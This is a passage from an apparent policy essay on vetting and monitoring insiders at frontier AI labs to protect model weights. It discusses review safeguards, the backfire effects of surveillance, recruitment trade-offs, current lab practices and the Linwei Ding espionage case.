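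RAND's SL4 list includes vetting investors and others with influence, to prevent them from pressing the company to weaken its security. It suggests adapting US government guidelines on foreign ownership of defence contractors. These would help expose a foreign state's hidden stake, but not a domestic investor's political plans. To find conflicts of interest, which are easier to prove than ambition, a lab's board could also have each executive declare outside investments, loans and political commitments every year, and pay an investigator to check the declarations.

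Vetting can also give an executive a way to get rid of opponents. The Department of Defense makes the commander alone accountable for deciding who is fit for duty. A lab's chief executive with the same authority could suspend a signer for refusing a request and cite concerns about reliability. In the PRP, a second official reviews removals, and in a lab that official should report to the board. The same official should also review suspensions, since a week without the signer might be all the executive needs. Pending requests should stay frozen until the review is complete, as they would if the signer had left.

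### Resentment and recruitment

Heavy monitoring can encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In a 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article, Chase Thiel and other management researchers described an experiment with about 200 US employees. They told half of them that they would be under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone a chance to cheat. The people under surveillance cheated more, which the researchers attributed to monitored people feeling less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker when people thought their employer treated them fairly. Cheating on a short task is very different from stealing a model, but resentment is one of the motives that insider threat programmes look for.

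Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reported in 2016 that organizations had fewer insider incidents when staff felt supported by their employer. The evidence came from surveys, so the incidents may instead have led employers to treat staff more harshly. A lab can still follow the researchers' advice easily by explaining what it monitors and why, letting people see and correct the information it holds about them, and helping with debt or illness before it becomes a reason for suspicion.

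Recruitment is a more immediate problem for a lab that adopts the level 4 rules. Researchers would have to get their foreign travel approved, disclose their relationships and submit their social media posts for review, while a rival might offer the same work without these conditions. To lose fewer researchers, the lab can apply the rules only to people with direct access to the weights or the most valuable know-how, and pay them extra. Other researchers could use the weights through a narrow interface and avoid most of the intrusion.

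### What labs do now

Frontier labs have published little about how they vet staff. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened the screening of employees and recruits because of concern about Chinese espionage. In July 2025 it reported that OpenAI had begun restricting sensitive projects to approved staff, which resembles the compartments that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want. Anthropic plans to have AI search its records for worrying behaviour by staff, which would come close to the behaviour monitoring that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, although the ASL-3 standard Anthropic adopted in 2025 does not cover the insiders with the most access.

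A background check at hiring cannot find misconduct that begins years later. Linwei Ding had been a software engineer at Google for years when he began copying thousands of pages about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account while working with start-ups in China. A US jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. According to prosecutors, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make it look as though he was at work while he was in China. Comparing his badge records with his travel might have revealed the misconduct, as might a report from the colleague.

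No frontier lab appears to have published how many people hold its most sensitive positions or how many it has moved out of them. Someone judging a lab should ask for both numbers, and for the number of cases that began with a colleague's report. At the PRP's rates, a lab where 170 people have access to weights would move about five to eight of them each year. A lab's rate should be lower, since many of the PRP's removals were for drug use among young servicemen. But a lab that has moved nobody in several years should be able to show who has been checking the people in these positions.
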